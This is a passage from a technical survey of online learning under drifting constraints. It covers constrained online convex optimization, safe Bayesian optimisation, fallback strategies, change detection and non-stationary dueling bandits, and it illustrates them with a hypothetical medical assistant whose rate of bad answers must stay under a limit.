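*Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* gives similar rates that hold at every round t, without the learner knowing the horizon T. The 2024 method of Sinha and Vaze guaranteed a violation of order √T even in early rounds. If T is 10,000, √T is 100, while √t after 100 rounds is only 10. The logarithms in the newer bound make it large, though. Against a fixed comparator, with slopes and diameter of at most 1, the explicit limit on hard violation after 10,000 rounds is about 90,000. The violation can never exceed 10,000 in that time, and the bound becomes informative only after about four million rounds. *Constrained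 Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) reduces the logarithms, giving a hard violation of order √t log t. The bound for obeying the last revealed rule has no logarithms and a constant of 1.

All these algorithms need more information about the constraints than the result for the version that shipped. Si Salem's algorithm needs only that result, which is called bandit feedback. It is a primal-dual method that chooses each version with some probability and divides what it observes by that probability, which makes its estimates correct on average but very noisy for versions it rarely ships. It assumes a safety margin and advance knowledge of how much the target moves, and it guarantees regret of order √(PT) with soft violation of order √T.

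| Algorithm | Learner sees | Needs a safety margin | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whole constraint | No | 316 | 10 (hard) |
| Supantha and Sinha | Whole constraint | No | 332 | 332 (hard) |
| *Optimal Anytime Algorithms* | Whole constraint | No | 332 | 332 (hard) |
| Si Salem | Values for the chosen action | Yes | 316 | 100 (soft) |

These are orders without constants or logarithms, for T = 10,000 and P = V_g = 10.

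Si Salem also states an alternative regret bound of V^(1/3)T^(2/3), where V measures changes in the losses only. As stated, this can't hold for rules that change arbitrarily. Suppose the risky version always loses 0, the safe one always loses 1, and a coin toss makes each round strict or lenient. The risky version is 1 over the limit in strict rounds and exactly at the limit in lenient ones, while the safe version is always ½ under. The comparator can ship the risky version with probability ⅓ in strict rounds and 1 in lenient ones, which averages ⅔. A learner whose choice can't depend on the toss can ship it only half the time before its expected violations exceed its slack. Its regret and soft violation add up to at least T/6 on average, even though V is zero. The √(PT) bound is consistent with this example, because the comparator's path length is proportional to T.

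### When actions change what happens next

So far, the learner's action has had no effect on the situation it faces in the next round. But in a conversation, each answer influences what the user asks next. An overly reassuring first reply might break no rule but lead the user to ask about skipping treatment.

A *Markov decision process* models this with a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost for each action in each state and a limit on the expected total cost. The learner has to find a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in every state. For the assistant, the state could be the conversation so far, and each bad medical answer could have a cost of 1.

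If each round consists of conversations of L turns, the whole policy can serve as the action x_t. Then f_t(x) is its expected total loss per conversation, and g_t(x) is its expected total cost minus the limit. If a policy is described by how often, on average, it takes each action in each state, both f_t and g_t are weighted sums of these frequencies, and so convex. The earlier algorithms therefore apply as long as the transition probabilities are known and fixed, though losses and violations can be up to L times larger. The safe action becomes a safe policy, which must stay within the limit over a whole conversation.

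Users' reactions can drift too. Suppose that from one round to the next, the cost of any action changes by at most c, and at each turn a share q of the probability moves from some next states to others. The learner uses a policy that satisfied the last round's rule under the last round's reactions. Its expected cost per conversation can then rise by at most

cL + qL(L − 1)/2.

The second term is quadratic because an unexpected reaction early on can affect every later turn. With 20 turns and c = q = 0.01, the changed costs add at most 0.2 to the expected total, and the changed reactions add at most 1.9. A developer who tracks only changes in the written rules could miss most of the possible violation.

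The transition probabilities are also harder to observe than a written rule. The developer has to estimate them from conversations, which provide data only on the states the current policy reaches. If the assistant avoids a risky topic, its developer learns little about how users' behaviour on that topic is changing.

Primal-dual methods extend to this setting by training the policy on the loss plus λ times the cost. A conversation's total loss can be as high as L, so the weight λ at which the safe policy has a lower combined loss than every policy that breaks the rule rises from 1/ρ to L/ρ. For 20 turns and a margin ρ of 0.1, the weight rises from 10 to 200, and the resulting bound on soft violation is 20 times weaker.

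Under hard violation, careful rounds can't offset harmful ones, but because g_t is an expected total, careful conversations can still offset harmful ones within the same round. A developer can prevent this by making the number of bad answers so far in the conversation part of the state, and counting a cost only for bad answers beyond that conversation's limit.

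## Can a learner avoid every violation while the rules drift?

The guarantees so far let a learner keep breaking the rules as long as the total violation grows slowly, which isn't enough if a single breach is intolerable. Over a million rounds, a hard violation of order √T is of order 1,000 units, which could mean 1,000 breaches of one unit each.

Limiting the size of each violation doesn't prevent violations either. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* describes an earlier method by Kolev and co-authors that keeps the violation in round t to order 1/√t. A learner could stay within that limit and still break the rule in every round, for example by 0.1 in round 100 and by 0.001 in round one million.

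### Leaving room for the next change

To avoid every violation, the learner has to leave room for changes it hasn't seen yet. Suppose that no action's constraint value can change by more than δ per round, and that the learner's latest information about the rule is k rounds old. An action that satisfied the old rule with kδ to spare still satisfies the current one:

g_t(x) ≤ g_{t−k}(x) + kδ ≤ −kδ + kδ = 0.

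For example, suppose the limit of five bad medical answers per thousand can tighten by 0.1 a month, and the developer learns of changes three months late. The developer should then ship only versions that give at most 4.7 bad answers per thousand.

Such a version has to exist, so some action must have a safety margin ρ of at least kδ, which means the drift δ can be at most ρ/k per round. The assistant's safest version has a margin of three bad answers per thousand, so with a three-month delay the developer can tolerate a drift of one bad answer per thousand each month, or twice that if the delay is halved.

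At any higher speed, no learner can be sure of avoiding violations, even if some action is safe in every round. Suppose the rules require answers of moderate length, within ρ of a centre that can move by δ per round. An answer at the centre always has a margin of ρ. A coin toss decides whether the centre moves up or down by δ in each of the next k rounds, and the learner must act before it sees any of this movement. The two possible centres end up 2kδ apart. If kδ is larger than ρ, the two permitted ranges don't overlap, so any length the learner picks has at least a 50% chance of breaking the rule. With a margin of 0.1 and a delay of 10 rounds, this happens at any drift above 0.01 per round.

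### What the buffer costs

A buffer excludes the actions closest to the limit, which are often the most useful ones. If losses and constraints are convex, mixing a safer action with one at the limit bounds the extra loss. For example, if the limit is five bad answers per thousand, the developer could give the safest version, with two per thousand, to a tenth of users and a version at the limit to everyone else. The average is 4.7 per thousand, and the loss rises by a tenth of the difference between the two versions' losses.

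The learner actually needs up to twice this much room, because the best action under the current rule may have broken the old rule by as much as kδ. If w is the share of the safest action in the mixture, the mixture satisfies the old rule with kδ to spare when

(1 − w)kδ − wρ = −kδ, so w = 2kδ/(ρ + kδ).

If losses lie between 0 and 1, the buffer adds at most w to the loss per round. The table shows this for a margin of 0.1 and a drift of 0.001 per round.

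| Delay in rounds | Buffer | Largest cost per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 |

With a delay of 100 rounds, the buffer takes up the whole margin, and the learner may have nothing left but the safest action.

*Safety in the Face of Adversity* analyses the case of a one-round delay. In each round, the learner plays the action that would have been best in the previous round if the constraint had been stricter by δ. It never violates a constraint if it starts from a known safe action, sees the full loss and constraint without error after each action, and always has some action that satisfies the current constraint by a fixed margin. That action may differ from round to round.

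The paper bounds the regret against the best allowed action in each round. With V_g = δT, the bound is of order (V + V_g)^(1/3)T^(2/3) for convex losses and √((V + V_g)T) for strongly convex ones. The mixture argument gives a smaller bound for the same strategy, 2V + 2V_g/ρ. For T = 10,000, V = V_g = 10 and a margin of ρ = 0.1, the smaller bound is 220, while the paper's two bounds are of order 1,260 and 450.

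The paper leaves lower bounds open, but the earlier example of a limit that flips at random shows that the loss can't always be avoided. A learner that never exceeds that limit has to give up about V_g in total.

Solving a full constrained problem every round can be slow, so the paper also gives a faster algorithm that uses a penalty weight. The weight falls in small steps while the learner has more than δ to spare. When the learner has less, the weight jumps by enough to restore the buffer within one round. No single step size works for both the decreases and the jumps. This algorithm also avoids every violation, but for convex losses its regret bound is of order (V + V_g)^(1/7)T^(6/7), or about 4,100 in the example.

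### Noisy measurements

The buffer argument assumes exact information. Suppose instead that the developer knows how the versions compare with one another, but has to estimate from noisy readings how far the rule has shifted for all of them. Both the noise and the lag must then fit inside the margin. If the developer averages the last w readings and allows for three standard errors, the condition is

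3σ/√w + wδ/2 ≤ ρ.

With σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, the earlier window-length calculation gives a tolerable drift of 8ρ³/(27 × 9σ²), or about 0.00013 per round, and a window of about 506 readings. If the readings were exact and one round old, the learner could tolerate a drift of 0.1 per round, about 760 times as fast. If the noisy readings also arrive 500 rounds late, the limit falls to about 0.00005 per round.

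At these speeds, errors use up the whole margin, so the learner may never be able to move away from the safest action. It can keep half the margin free for better actions only if the rule drifts eight times more slowly.

Allowing for three standard errors doesn't rule out every violation. If the noise is normally distributed, it exceeds this allowance in the dangerous direction in about 13 of every 10,000 rounds. To be 90% sure that this never happens in 10,000 rounds, the developer has to allow for about 4.3 standard errors, which halves the tolerable drift to about 0.000065.

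Bad medical answers are rare, so a single audited answer has a standard deviation of only about 0.07. But the margin of three per thousand is also much smaller than 0.1. At three standard errors, the developer has to average about 11,000 recent answers, and the true rate must not rise by more than two per thousand while the developer collects them.

Noise can also force a careful learner to guard against drift that doesn't exist. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* compares two cases that look identical to the learner. In one, the limit is always ½ and each reading is off by, say, 0.1 in a random direction. In the other, the readings are exact but the limit moves up or down by 0.1 at random. To be safe in the second case, a learner has to stay at 0.4 or below. If the first case is true, and each unit below the limit adds one unit of loss, this caution adds 1,000 units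 of loss over 10,000 rounds for no benefit.

### Starting from one safe action

With bandit feedback, the developer has to guess how the versions it didn't ship would have done. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* points out that the first rounds are then the most critical, because a learner with no information can't select a safe action. It has to start with at least one action already known to be safe and expand the set of safe actions from there.

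To expand safely, the learner must know how much the constraint can differ between similar actions. If the current version is one bad answer per thousand under the limit, and each small step towards openness adds at most 0.5 more per thousand, the next two steps are safe. If a test shows that the second step added less than expected, the developer can go further.

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, study this problem for a rule that doesn't change. Their algorithm keeps track of every constraint function consistent with its noisy readings. From these it works out a larger set of actions that might be safe and a smaller set of actions that are safe under all of them. An ordinary online learner picks an action from the larger set, and the algorithm then moves it into the smaller one. For linear constraints, it scales the action back towards a safe centre.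 With high probability, every action it takes is safe, and for linear losses the regret is of order (d/b)√T, up to logarithms, where d is the number of features and b is the radius of the region known to be safe at the start.

But the learner may learn nothing from a safe starting point. In Sridharan and Yoo's counterexample, the only action known to be safe is zero, and the constraint is a weighted sum of the action's features. At zero, this sum is zero for any weights, so the learner gets no information about them and can never safely try another action. A version of the assistant that refuses every medical question has the same problem, since its refusals give no evidence about how a more open version would answer. Sridharan and Yoo prove that regret grows in proportion to T whenever the learner can't expand its safe set and every action in that set is worse than the best safe action.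 If the learner only had to keep the total violation small, it could choose actions from the larger set and learn from its mistakes.

A safe action with room to spare is much more useful. Hutchinson and Alizadeh (2025), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps*, also assume a fixed constraint, and their learner sees the constraint's exact value and slope only at the action it took. After each step to reduce the loss, the learner takes another towards satisfying a slightly stricter version of the constraint. If it starts from an action known to have room to spare, it satisfies the constraint in every round, with regret of order √T. Without such a starting action, it may violate the constraint during roughly the first log T rounds.

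### Safety certificates expire

Once the rules drift, the tests that justified expanding the safe set become outdated. If an action passed its last test with slack s, and drift can reduce that slack by up to δ per round, the learner can rely on the action for only s/δ more rounds. Suppose the limit is five bad answers per thousand and a version's rate can rise by 0.2 per thousand each month. A version that tested at four per thousand can be relied on for five months, but one that tested at 4.9 for only about two weeks.

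The most useful versions may therefore need the most frequent tests, and the developer can keep only a limited number of certificates valid at once. If a certificate lasts 1,000 rounds and each test takes 100, the developer can maintain ten at a time, unless one test provides information about several similar versions. The certified set can shrink even if no version has become unsafe.

*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) builds this expiry into an algorithm called TVSafeOpt. It uses *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to past tests and predicts a value and a range of uncertainty for each untested action. An earlier algorithm, SafeOpt, uses such a model to expand the set of actions it treats as safe, but it assumes the rules never change. Each round, TVSafeOpt widens its old ranges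 by the most the rules could have changed, and it counts an action as safe only if there is also enough margin for the next change.

With high probability, every action in TVSafeOpt's set is safe at all times. This guarantee requires a set of actions that are safe at the start, and known limits on how fast the rules can change over time and between similar actions. Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a nearly optimal action, but their proof covers only periods when the rewards and rules have stopped changing.

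The first test of TVSafeOpt used a disc of permitted actions that moves back and forth by its own radius every 50 rounds. The starting action was unsafe at rounds 30 and 170, but SafeOpt still counted it as safe. The sets of actions that TVSafeOpt counted as safe stayed inside the permitted disc in the rounds shown, and its regret was 77.3% lower than SafeOpt's.

In a simulated gas compressor station, TVSafeOpt was safer than SafeOpt but performed worse. Its safe sets contained 73.9% fewer violations, but they covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region, and its regret was 74.9% higher. Some violations remained because the experiments used a simpler version of the algorithm, which the safety theorem doesn't cover. This version leaves out the limits on change because they are hard to estimate in practice.

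### Can the learner retreat?

A common safeguard is a *fallback*, a cautious action that the learner returns to when something seems wrong. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023) tests this on small drones. Its algorithm tries flight-control settings and compares each flight with its model's prediction. If the difference is too large, the algorithm discards its old data, returns to a backup controller and starts exploring again.

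In one simulation, some of the drone's control gains dropped to 65% of their original values partway through. A version of SafeOpt that never stopped exploring crashed in all 50 runs because it kept trying settings that had been safe before the change. The algorithm with the fallback never crashed, but neither did a version of SafeOpt that had stopped exploring before the change. On real drones, after a larger cut, both versions of SafeOpt crashed in two of ten runs and the algorithm with the fallback crashed in none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

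The safety proof assumes that the backup controller is safe in all conditions and that the algorithm detects every important change. It also assumes that the drone survives the change with whatever settings it is using at the time. This last assumption is unavoidable because the algorithm detects a change only from a completed flight.

Rolling back also takes time. If the developer's information is k rounds old and a rollback takes r rounds, the version in use needs a buffer of (k + r)δ. With a drift of 0.1 bad answers per thousand each month, a three-month delay and a one-month rollback, the buffer is 0.4 bad answers per thousand.

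The fallback's certificate expires too. If its last test showed a margin of three and its rate can rise by 0.2 a month, the developer has to retest it within 15 months. The developer may have little recent data on the fallback, because users rarely see it. Continuously sending it a small share of requests would help. Keeping several fallbacks helps only if the same change is unlikely to make all of them unsafe. For example, a version that refuses medical questions and one that gives only general advice could both break a new rule against withholding urgent information.

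If every available action becomes unsafe, no learner can obey the rules. TVSafeOpt stops when its safe set is empty, but the compressors must still run or shut down, and either choice might break a rule. Someone then has to decide which violation is less harmful, or change the rules.

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) allows for a fallback whose performance changes. Its method, SPIN, starts with an existing policy, such as a doctor's original insulin prescription, and looks for a better one. SPIN estimates how well each policy would have performed in past episodes, fits a trend to those estimates and uses it to forecast the policy's future performance. The new policy replaces the old one only if a cautious forecast for the new one is better than an optimistic forecast for the old one. SPIN uses separate data to choose the new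 policy and to test it, since a policy chosen because it did well on some data would probably pass a test on the same data.

The method assumes that performance changes smoothly and that the policy's own actions don't cause the drift. Even if both assumptions hold, the intended confidence level is guaranteed only in the limit of infinitely many episodes.

Chandak and colleagues compared SPIN with a similar safety test that ignored drift, using simulations of a recommender system whose users' interests changed with the seasons. The target was to keep the chance of choosing a policy worse than the original at or below 5%.

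| Speed of drift | SPIN: failures | SPIN: improvement | Ignoring drift: failures | Ignoring drift: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.62 | 0.0% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.28 | 19.8% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 6.4% | 0.21 | 15.3% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 0.18 | 11.9% | 0.07 |

SPIN slightly missed the target at the two higher speeds, but whenever there was drift, it did much better than the test that ignored it. That test failed most often when drift was slowest. Faster drift made past results more variable, which lowered the test's confidence, so it kept the original policy more often. When drift was slow, its confidence stayed high even though the results were outdated. Developers therefore can't assume that slow drift is safe to ignore.

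Under SPIN's definition, however, a new policy is safe if it does at least as well as the old one, even if both have become dangerous. For example, if a patient's response to insulin changes, the original prescription may cause harm, but keeping it would still count as safe. A developer with an absolute limit on harm has to test the old policy against that limit too.

### Zero violation in total

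Some papers use "zero violation" for a much weaker guarantee than safety in every round. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, claim zero violation for constrained Markov decision processes in which the rewards, constraints and transition probabilities all drift. But they measure only expected soft violation, which lets episodes that stay well within the constraints offset episodes that break them.

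The algorithm aims for a stricter limit than the real one, so that a later surplus can offset earlier violations. This extra strictness has to fit inside the safety margin, as the buffer did. It shrinks only in proportion to K^(−1/5), up to logarithms, where K is the number of episodes, so the theorem requires a very large K. Even with two states, two actions, two steps per episode and a margin of 1, K must exceed 10^42 to meet the theorem's condition. If each episode were a conversation, a billion conversations a day would take more than 10^33 days to reach that number. The total violation could reach zero much sooner in practice, since the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. Even then, the guarantee would apply only to the expected total, so it would not rule out a violation in any particular conversation.

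## Can a learner cope without knowing how fast preferences are changing?

A developer rarely knows how much users' tastes will change over the next year. A learner that only has to keep its regret low can often do so without knowing this, but one that has to avoid every violation needs a known limit on the drift. A learner that sees only which of two answers a user preferred may be unable to tell which changes matter.

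The restarting learner needs the variation budget V because its best block length is (T/V)^(2/3). With T = 10,000 and V = 10, the blocks last 100 rounds, and the regret bound consists of 1,000 points for noise and 2,000 for outdated data. A developer who assumes eight times too much drift makes the blocks four times too short, which doubles the noise term to 2,000. Assuming eight times too little makes them four times too long, and the term for outdated data rises to 8,000. Overestimating the drift is therefore the cheaper mistake. (Here it even lowers the total slightly, because the formula for the block length leaves out constants.)

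When drift is measured by path length P, overestimating and underestimating it by the same factor raise the regret bound equally. Si Salem bounds the regret of a learner whose step size is proportional to η by about (P/η + η)√T, leaving out constants and logarithms. The best η is √P, which gives a bound of 2,000 for P = 100 and T = 10,000. If the developer sets η using a guess for P that is 16 times too high or too low, the bound rises to 4,250.

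### Several memories at once

With full information, the learner can run copies of itself with different memory lengths and shift weight towards the ones that perform best. The method of Zhang, Lu and Zhou does much the same with step sizes when P is unknown. For a horizon of 10,000 rounds, 14 copies with lengths of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 8,192 rounds are enough to ensure that one is within a factor of two of the best length.

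This works less well with bandit feedback, as Wei and Luo (2021) point out in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, because the learner has to use a memory length for a while to find out how good it is. The "Bandit-over-Bandits" method of Cheung and colleagues treats the choice of memory length as a second bandit problem. According to Auer, Chen and colleagues (2019) in *Achieving Optimal Dynamic Regret for Non-stationary Bandits without Prior Information*, this adds a term of order T^(3/4) to the regret bound, or about 1,000 points over 10,000 rounds. That roughly doubles the bound when V is 10 and raises it from about 100 to 1,100 when V is 0.01.

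If every request comes with the correct answer, the learner can choose its memory length from the data. The algorithm of Hanneke and colleagues looks for the longest recent window on which some rule makes at most roughly d mistakes, where d is the VC dimension. Suppose the true rule drifts by Δ per round. Today's rule then disagrees with the answer from i rounds ago with probability up to iΔ, so it makes up to about m²Δ/2 mistakes on the last m examples. This bound reaches d when m is about √(2d/Δ), which is the same order as the best window when the drift rate is known.

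The resulting error bound is essentially the same as for a learner that knows the drift rates, even if those rates vary over time. But the constants are again large. With d = 10, the version of the algorithm in the proof doesn't shorten its window until every rule has made more than 1,500 mistakes on some recent stretch.

### Testing for change

With bandit feedback, a learner can test for changes and restart only when it finds one. But once it settles on the brief version, it gets no ratings of the thorough one and can't notice if users start to prefer it. To detect such a change, it has to keep trying versions it believes are worse.

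Auer, Gajane and Ortner (2019), in *Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm*, gave the first algorithm to achieve an optimal regret rate without knowing the number of changes. It starts checks at random times, and a check for a change of size ε uses a version about 1/ε² times. The algorithm runs such a check only if the version's known shortfall is at most about ε, so the check loses at most about 1/ε points. It starts these checks with a probability proportional to ε, so it checks most often for large changes, which do the most damage if missed, and the expected loss is about the same for every size of change.

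With K versions and S periods of unchanging preferences, the regret is of order √(KST), up to logarithms. Auer and colleagues report that the same algorithm also achieves regret of order (KV)^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √(KT), up to logarithms, and that a related algorithm extends these rates to learners that see each user's request before choosing. Even a learner that knew S or V could improve on these rates only by logarithmic factors.

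Testing for changes can beat a fixed memory length, even one chosen with knowledge of S. If preferences change four times in 10,000 rounds, S is 5 and √(ST) is about 220. Restarting on a fixed schedule gives at best S^(1/3)T^(2/3), or about 790, because the learner keeps discarding good data between changes.

Wei and Luo tried to extend these rates to many other problems, including Markov decision processes, with a method called MASTER. MASTER takes any suitable algorithm for a fixed goal and randomly schedules copies of it with different durations. The learner always follows the shortest copy scheduled at that moment, so short copies can reveal large changes quickly and longer ones can reveal small changes.

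MASTER's tests are too conservative to be useful. In *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) proved that the tests can't detect anything if the horizon is shorter than 1.24 billion rounds. If each round were a new release, and releases came every five hours, that many rounds would take about 700,000 years. MASTER's regret bound also exceeds the largest possible regret until the horizon reaches about 4 × 10^14 rounds. If each round were a rated answer, reaching that horizon would take over 1,000 years at a billion answers a day.

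*DARLING* (2026) reports a more basic problem, an error in the proof of MASTER's optimal rates, and describes it as unlikely to have an easy fix. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* that the error invalidates the published proof. The 2019 results for bandits don't depend on that proof.

### How long a change goes unnoticed

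Averaging n readings with a standard deviation of σ leaves an error of about σ/√n, so a learner needs about σ²/Δ² readings to distinguish a change of size Δ from noise. If it loses Δ per round until then, it loses about σ²/Δ in total. Small changes can therefore lead to greater losses than large ones. With σ = 0.5, the learner needs 25 readings to notice a change of 0.1 and loses 2.5 points, while a change of 0.01 takes 2,500 readings to notice and leads to a loss of 25 points.

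A change of 0.005 would take 10,000 readings to detect, and the learner would lose 50 points in that time. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner would miss any smaller change but would also lose less from it. So the largest loss from one change over n rounds is about σ√n. Over S periods of T/S rounds each, these losses add up to about σ√(ST), the same rate in S and T as before.

A test that rarely gives false alarms needs many more readings to detect a change. One test that Gerogiannis and colleagues use compares the averages before and after every possible time of change, and signals a change if any split fits the data much better than a constant average. Its threshold has to be high because it checks so many splits. With the threshold from their experiments, a horizon of 10,000 and σ = 0.5, a change of 0.1 that comes after 5,000 readings takes about 1,070 further readings to detect, instead of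 25. The learner loses about 107 points during that delay.

Violations also accumulate during the delay. Suppose the rate of bad medical answers rises from the limit of five per thousand to six. The standard deviation of a single audited answer is about 0.07, so the developer needs about 5,000 audited answers to notice the rise, even if a difference of one standard error is enough evidence. If staff audit one answer in 100, the assistant gives 500,000 medical answers in that time, including about 500 more bad ones than the limit allows.

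Slow drift has no single moment of change to detect. The method of Gerogiannis and colleagues restarts an ordinary bandit algorithm whenever a test finds a change, and it regularly tries versions the algorithm would otherwise ignore. Their regret guarantee covers only abrupt changes that are large enough to detect and far enough apart. They also simulated gradual drift in three types of problem and compared their method with one that gives old data less weight and knows the true amount of drift. At the slowest drift, the weighting method had 7.3 times as much regret as theirs in one type of problem and 3.4 times as much in another. In two of the three types, the weighting method did better than theirs once the drift was fast enough.

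Restarting also discards knowledge that is still valid. A user who starts to want longer answers probably still wants accurate ones. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) presents a learner that forgets selectively. When a prediction is worse than usual for a user, the learner lowers its confidence in the combination of features involved but not in the rest. In tests with simulated changes in preferences, it chose between the responses of 21 language models for 1,500 users and scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate.

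In Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's method, a running average of prediction errors rises quickly after one bad prediction. They describe this as a detection delay of one interaction, but a single odd rating has the same effect, and the method triggered its forgetting step in about 40% of interactions. The learner still needs about σ²/Δ² readings to tell a real change from noise.

### Unknown drift when there are rules

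Some of the earlier guarantees for constraints don't require knowing the drift. For example, a learner can obey the most recently revealed rule without knowing V_g, but it has to see the whole rule after each round.

With bandit feedback, not knowing the drift mostly increases regret. When P and V are unknown, Si Salem's method divides the horizon into phases that double in length. In each phase, it runs several copies of the algorithm with different step sizes and learns how to mix them. Si Salem also compares this result with an earlier method by Deng and co-authors. For constrained Markov decision processes, Wei and colleagues use a version of Bandit-over-Bandits. The table shows the orders, without constants or other factors, for T = 10,000 rounds or episodes when P, V or the total variation is 10.

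| Method | Regret, known drift | Regret, unknown drift | Soft violation, known drift | Soft violation, unknown drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si Salem | √(PT) = 316 | √P × T^(2/3) = 1,470 | 100 | 100 |
| Deng and co-authors | V^(1/4)T^(3/4) = 1,780 | V × T^(3/4) = 10,000 | 1,780 | 10,000 |
| Wei and colleagues | V^(1/3)T^(4/5) = 3,410 | V^(1/3)T^(8/9) = 7,740 | 0 for very large T | 0 for very large T |

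Si Salem's violation bound stays the same because the safety margin limits the penalty weight however fast the target moves. The bounds for Deng and co-authors' method are no longer informative at this horizon when the drift is unknown.

A learner that must never break a rule can't adapt in this way, because its buffer depends on δ, the most the rule can change per round. In the earlier example with a three-month delay, the developer left a buffer of 0.3 bad answers per thousand because the limit could tighten by at most 0.1 a month. If the limit instead tightened by 0.5 a month, a version at the edge of the buffer would exceed the new limit by 1.2 per thousand before the developer found out.

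Past data can't rule out a sudden change, because a long period of slow change looks the same whether or not a sudden one follows. The developer needs a limit on δ from some other source. For example, the people who write the rules could promise to phase in every change.

### When users only compare two answers

Theorists study comparison feedback as the *dueling bandits* problem, in which the learner shows two options each round. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option at least half the time. Regret measures how far each option shown falls below a 50% chance of beating the current Condorcet winner, averaged over the two.

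Suppose the assistant has a brief, a medium and a thorough version. Users prefer brief to medium 60% of the time, and medium to thorough 60% of the time, so each of these margins is 10 percentage points above an even split. Two common assumptions limit how brief can do against thorough:

- *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires the margin of brief over thorough to be at least as large as either of the other two, so brief must win at least 60% of the time.
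- The *stochastic triangle inequality* requires that margin to be no larger than the other two combined, so brief can win at most 70% of the time.

Learning from comparisons doesn't by itself prevent a learner from adapting. Buening and Saha found a method with regret of order K√(ST) when the Condorcet winner changes about S times, without knowing S or assuming either condition. But S can be large even if most of the changes hardly matter.

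*Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2021) therefore counts only *significant shifts*, initially for learners that see numerical rewards. A significant shift occurs once every option has accumulated regret of at least about √(Kn) over some stretch of n rounds since the last significant shift. An option that has stayed below this threshold is called "safe", which here means only that its regret is low. In the earlier example, where two versions take turns at being better by 0.01, the best version changes 99 times in 100 months. There is no significant shift, because each version's total regret is at most about 0.5, far below the threshold of 14. If there are L significant shifts, a learner that sees numerical rewards can achieve regret of order √(KLT) without knowing L.

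*When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) shows that a learner that relies on comparisons cannot cope without knowing how fast preferences are changing if the only assumption is that a Condorcet winner exists, or even that strong stochastic transitivity holds. In the paper's example, a coin toss in each round decides between two sets of preferences, with ε much smaller than 1/√T.

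| Comparison | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Brief against thorough | Brief always wins | Thorough always wins |
| Brief against medium | Brief wins 50% + ε | Medium wins 50% + ε |
| Medium against thorough | Medium wins 50% + ε | Thorough wins 50% + ε |

The medium version is never more than ε behind the winner, so it stays safe and there are no significant shifts. The brief and thorough versions each lose every comparison with the winner in half of the rounds, so each has an average regret of ¼ per round. Whichever pair the learner shows, each option wins half the time over many tosses, so the learner can't tell from the comparisons which of the three options is safe.

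If each option is equally likely to be the safe one, the learner picks one of the other two in two-thirds of rounds on average, and its regret is about T/6. Suk and Agarwal's theorem gives a slightly weaker bound of T/8. With numerical rewards, the learner could recognize an option that was always close to the best by its high average reward.

The example is consistent with the bounds based on V and on changes of winner, since both measures grow in proportion to T here. But it violates the triangle inequality. If the medium version nearly ties with both of the others, that inequality requires those two to nearly tie as well, and then no choice could lose much. Suk and Agarwal give a similar example that satisfies the triangle inequality but violates transitivity.

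When both conditions hold, their algorithm achieves the target rate of √(KLT), up to logarithmic factors, without knowing L. It always shows a current candidate next to a randomly chosen option and drops options that have lost too much. It also reconsiders dropped options at random times in case preferences have changed. Most pairs are never compared, but under the two conditions the algorithm can bound the margin between two options from each one's results against the candidate. The regret bound includes a factor of log³T. With three options, no significant shifts and a leading constant of 1, it exceeds the largest possible regret until about 930 million rounds.

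The Bradley–Terry model, which developers often use in RLHF, satisfies both conditions. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines how often one answer beats the other. But real users may not fit this model. Suppose a third of users rank the versions brief > medium > thorough, a third rank them medium > thorough > brief, and a third rank them thorough > brief > medium. Two-thirds of users then prefer brief to medium, two-thirds medium to thorough, and two-thirds thorough to brief, so there is no Condorcet winner.

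### Other ways to choose a winner

The *Borda winner* is the option with the best average chance of beating a randomly drawn option. At least one always exists, even when preferences form a cycle. Suk and Agarwal (2024) give an algorithm for tracking it in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*. Its regret against the current Borda winner is of order L^(1/3)K^(1/3)T^(2/3), where L now counts significant shifts in Borda regret. The algorithm doesn't need L as an input, and no learner can achieve a better rate. With three options, 10,000 rounds and no shifts, this is about 670, compared with 170 for √(KT). The rate is worse because the learner has to keep showing poor options to find out how often the others beat them.

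In the coin-toss example, the medium version is no longer safe by this standard. The winner has a ⅔ chance of beating a random option and the medium version has a ½ chance, so the medium version loses ⅙ per round. A significant Borda shift then occurs at least once every 650 rounds or so, and the bound doesn't guarantee sublinear regret.

The 2024 paper also allows the random opponent to be drawn according to any set of weights. Putting all the weight on the Condorcet winner turns Borda regret into Condorcet regret, which gives an adaptive bound of order K^(2/3)T^(2/3) times the cube root of the number of approximate changes of winner. The bound requires the winner to do at least as well against each opponent as any other option, but allows cycles among the other options.

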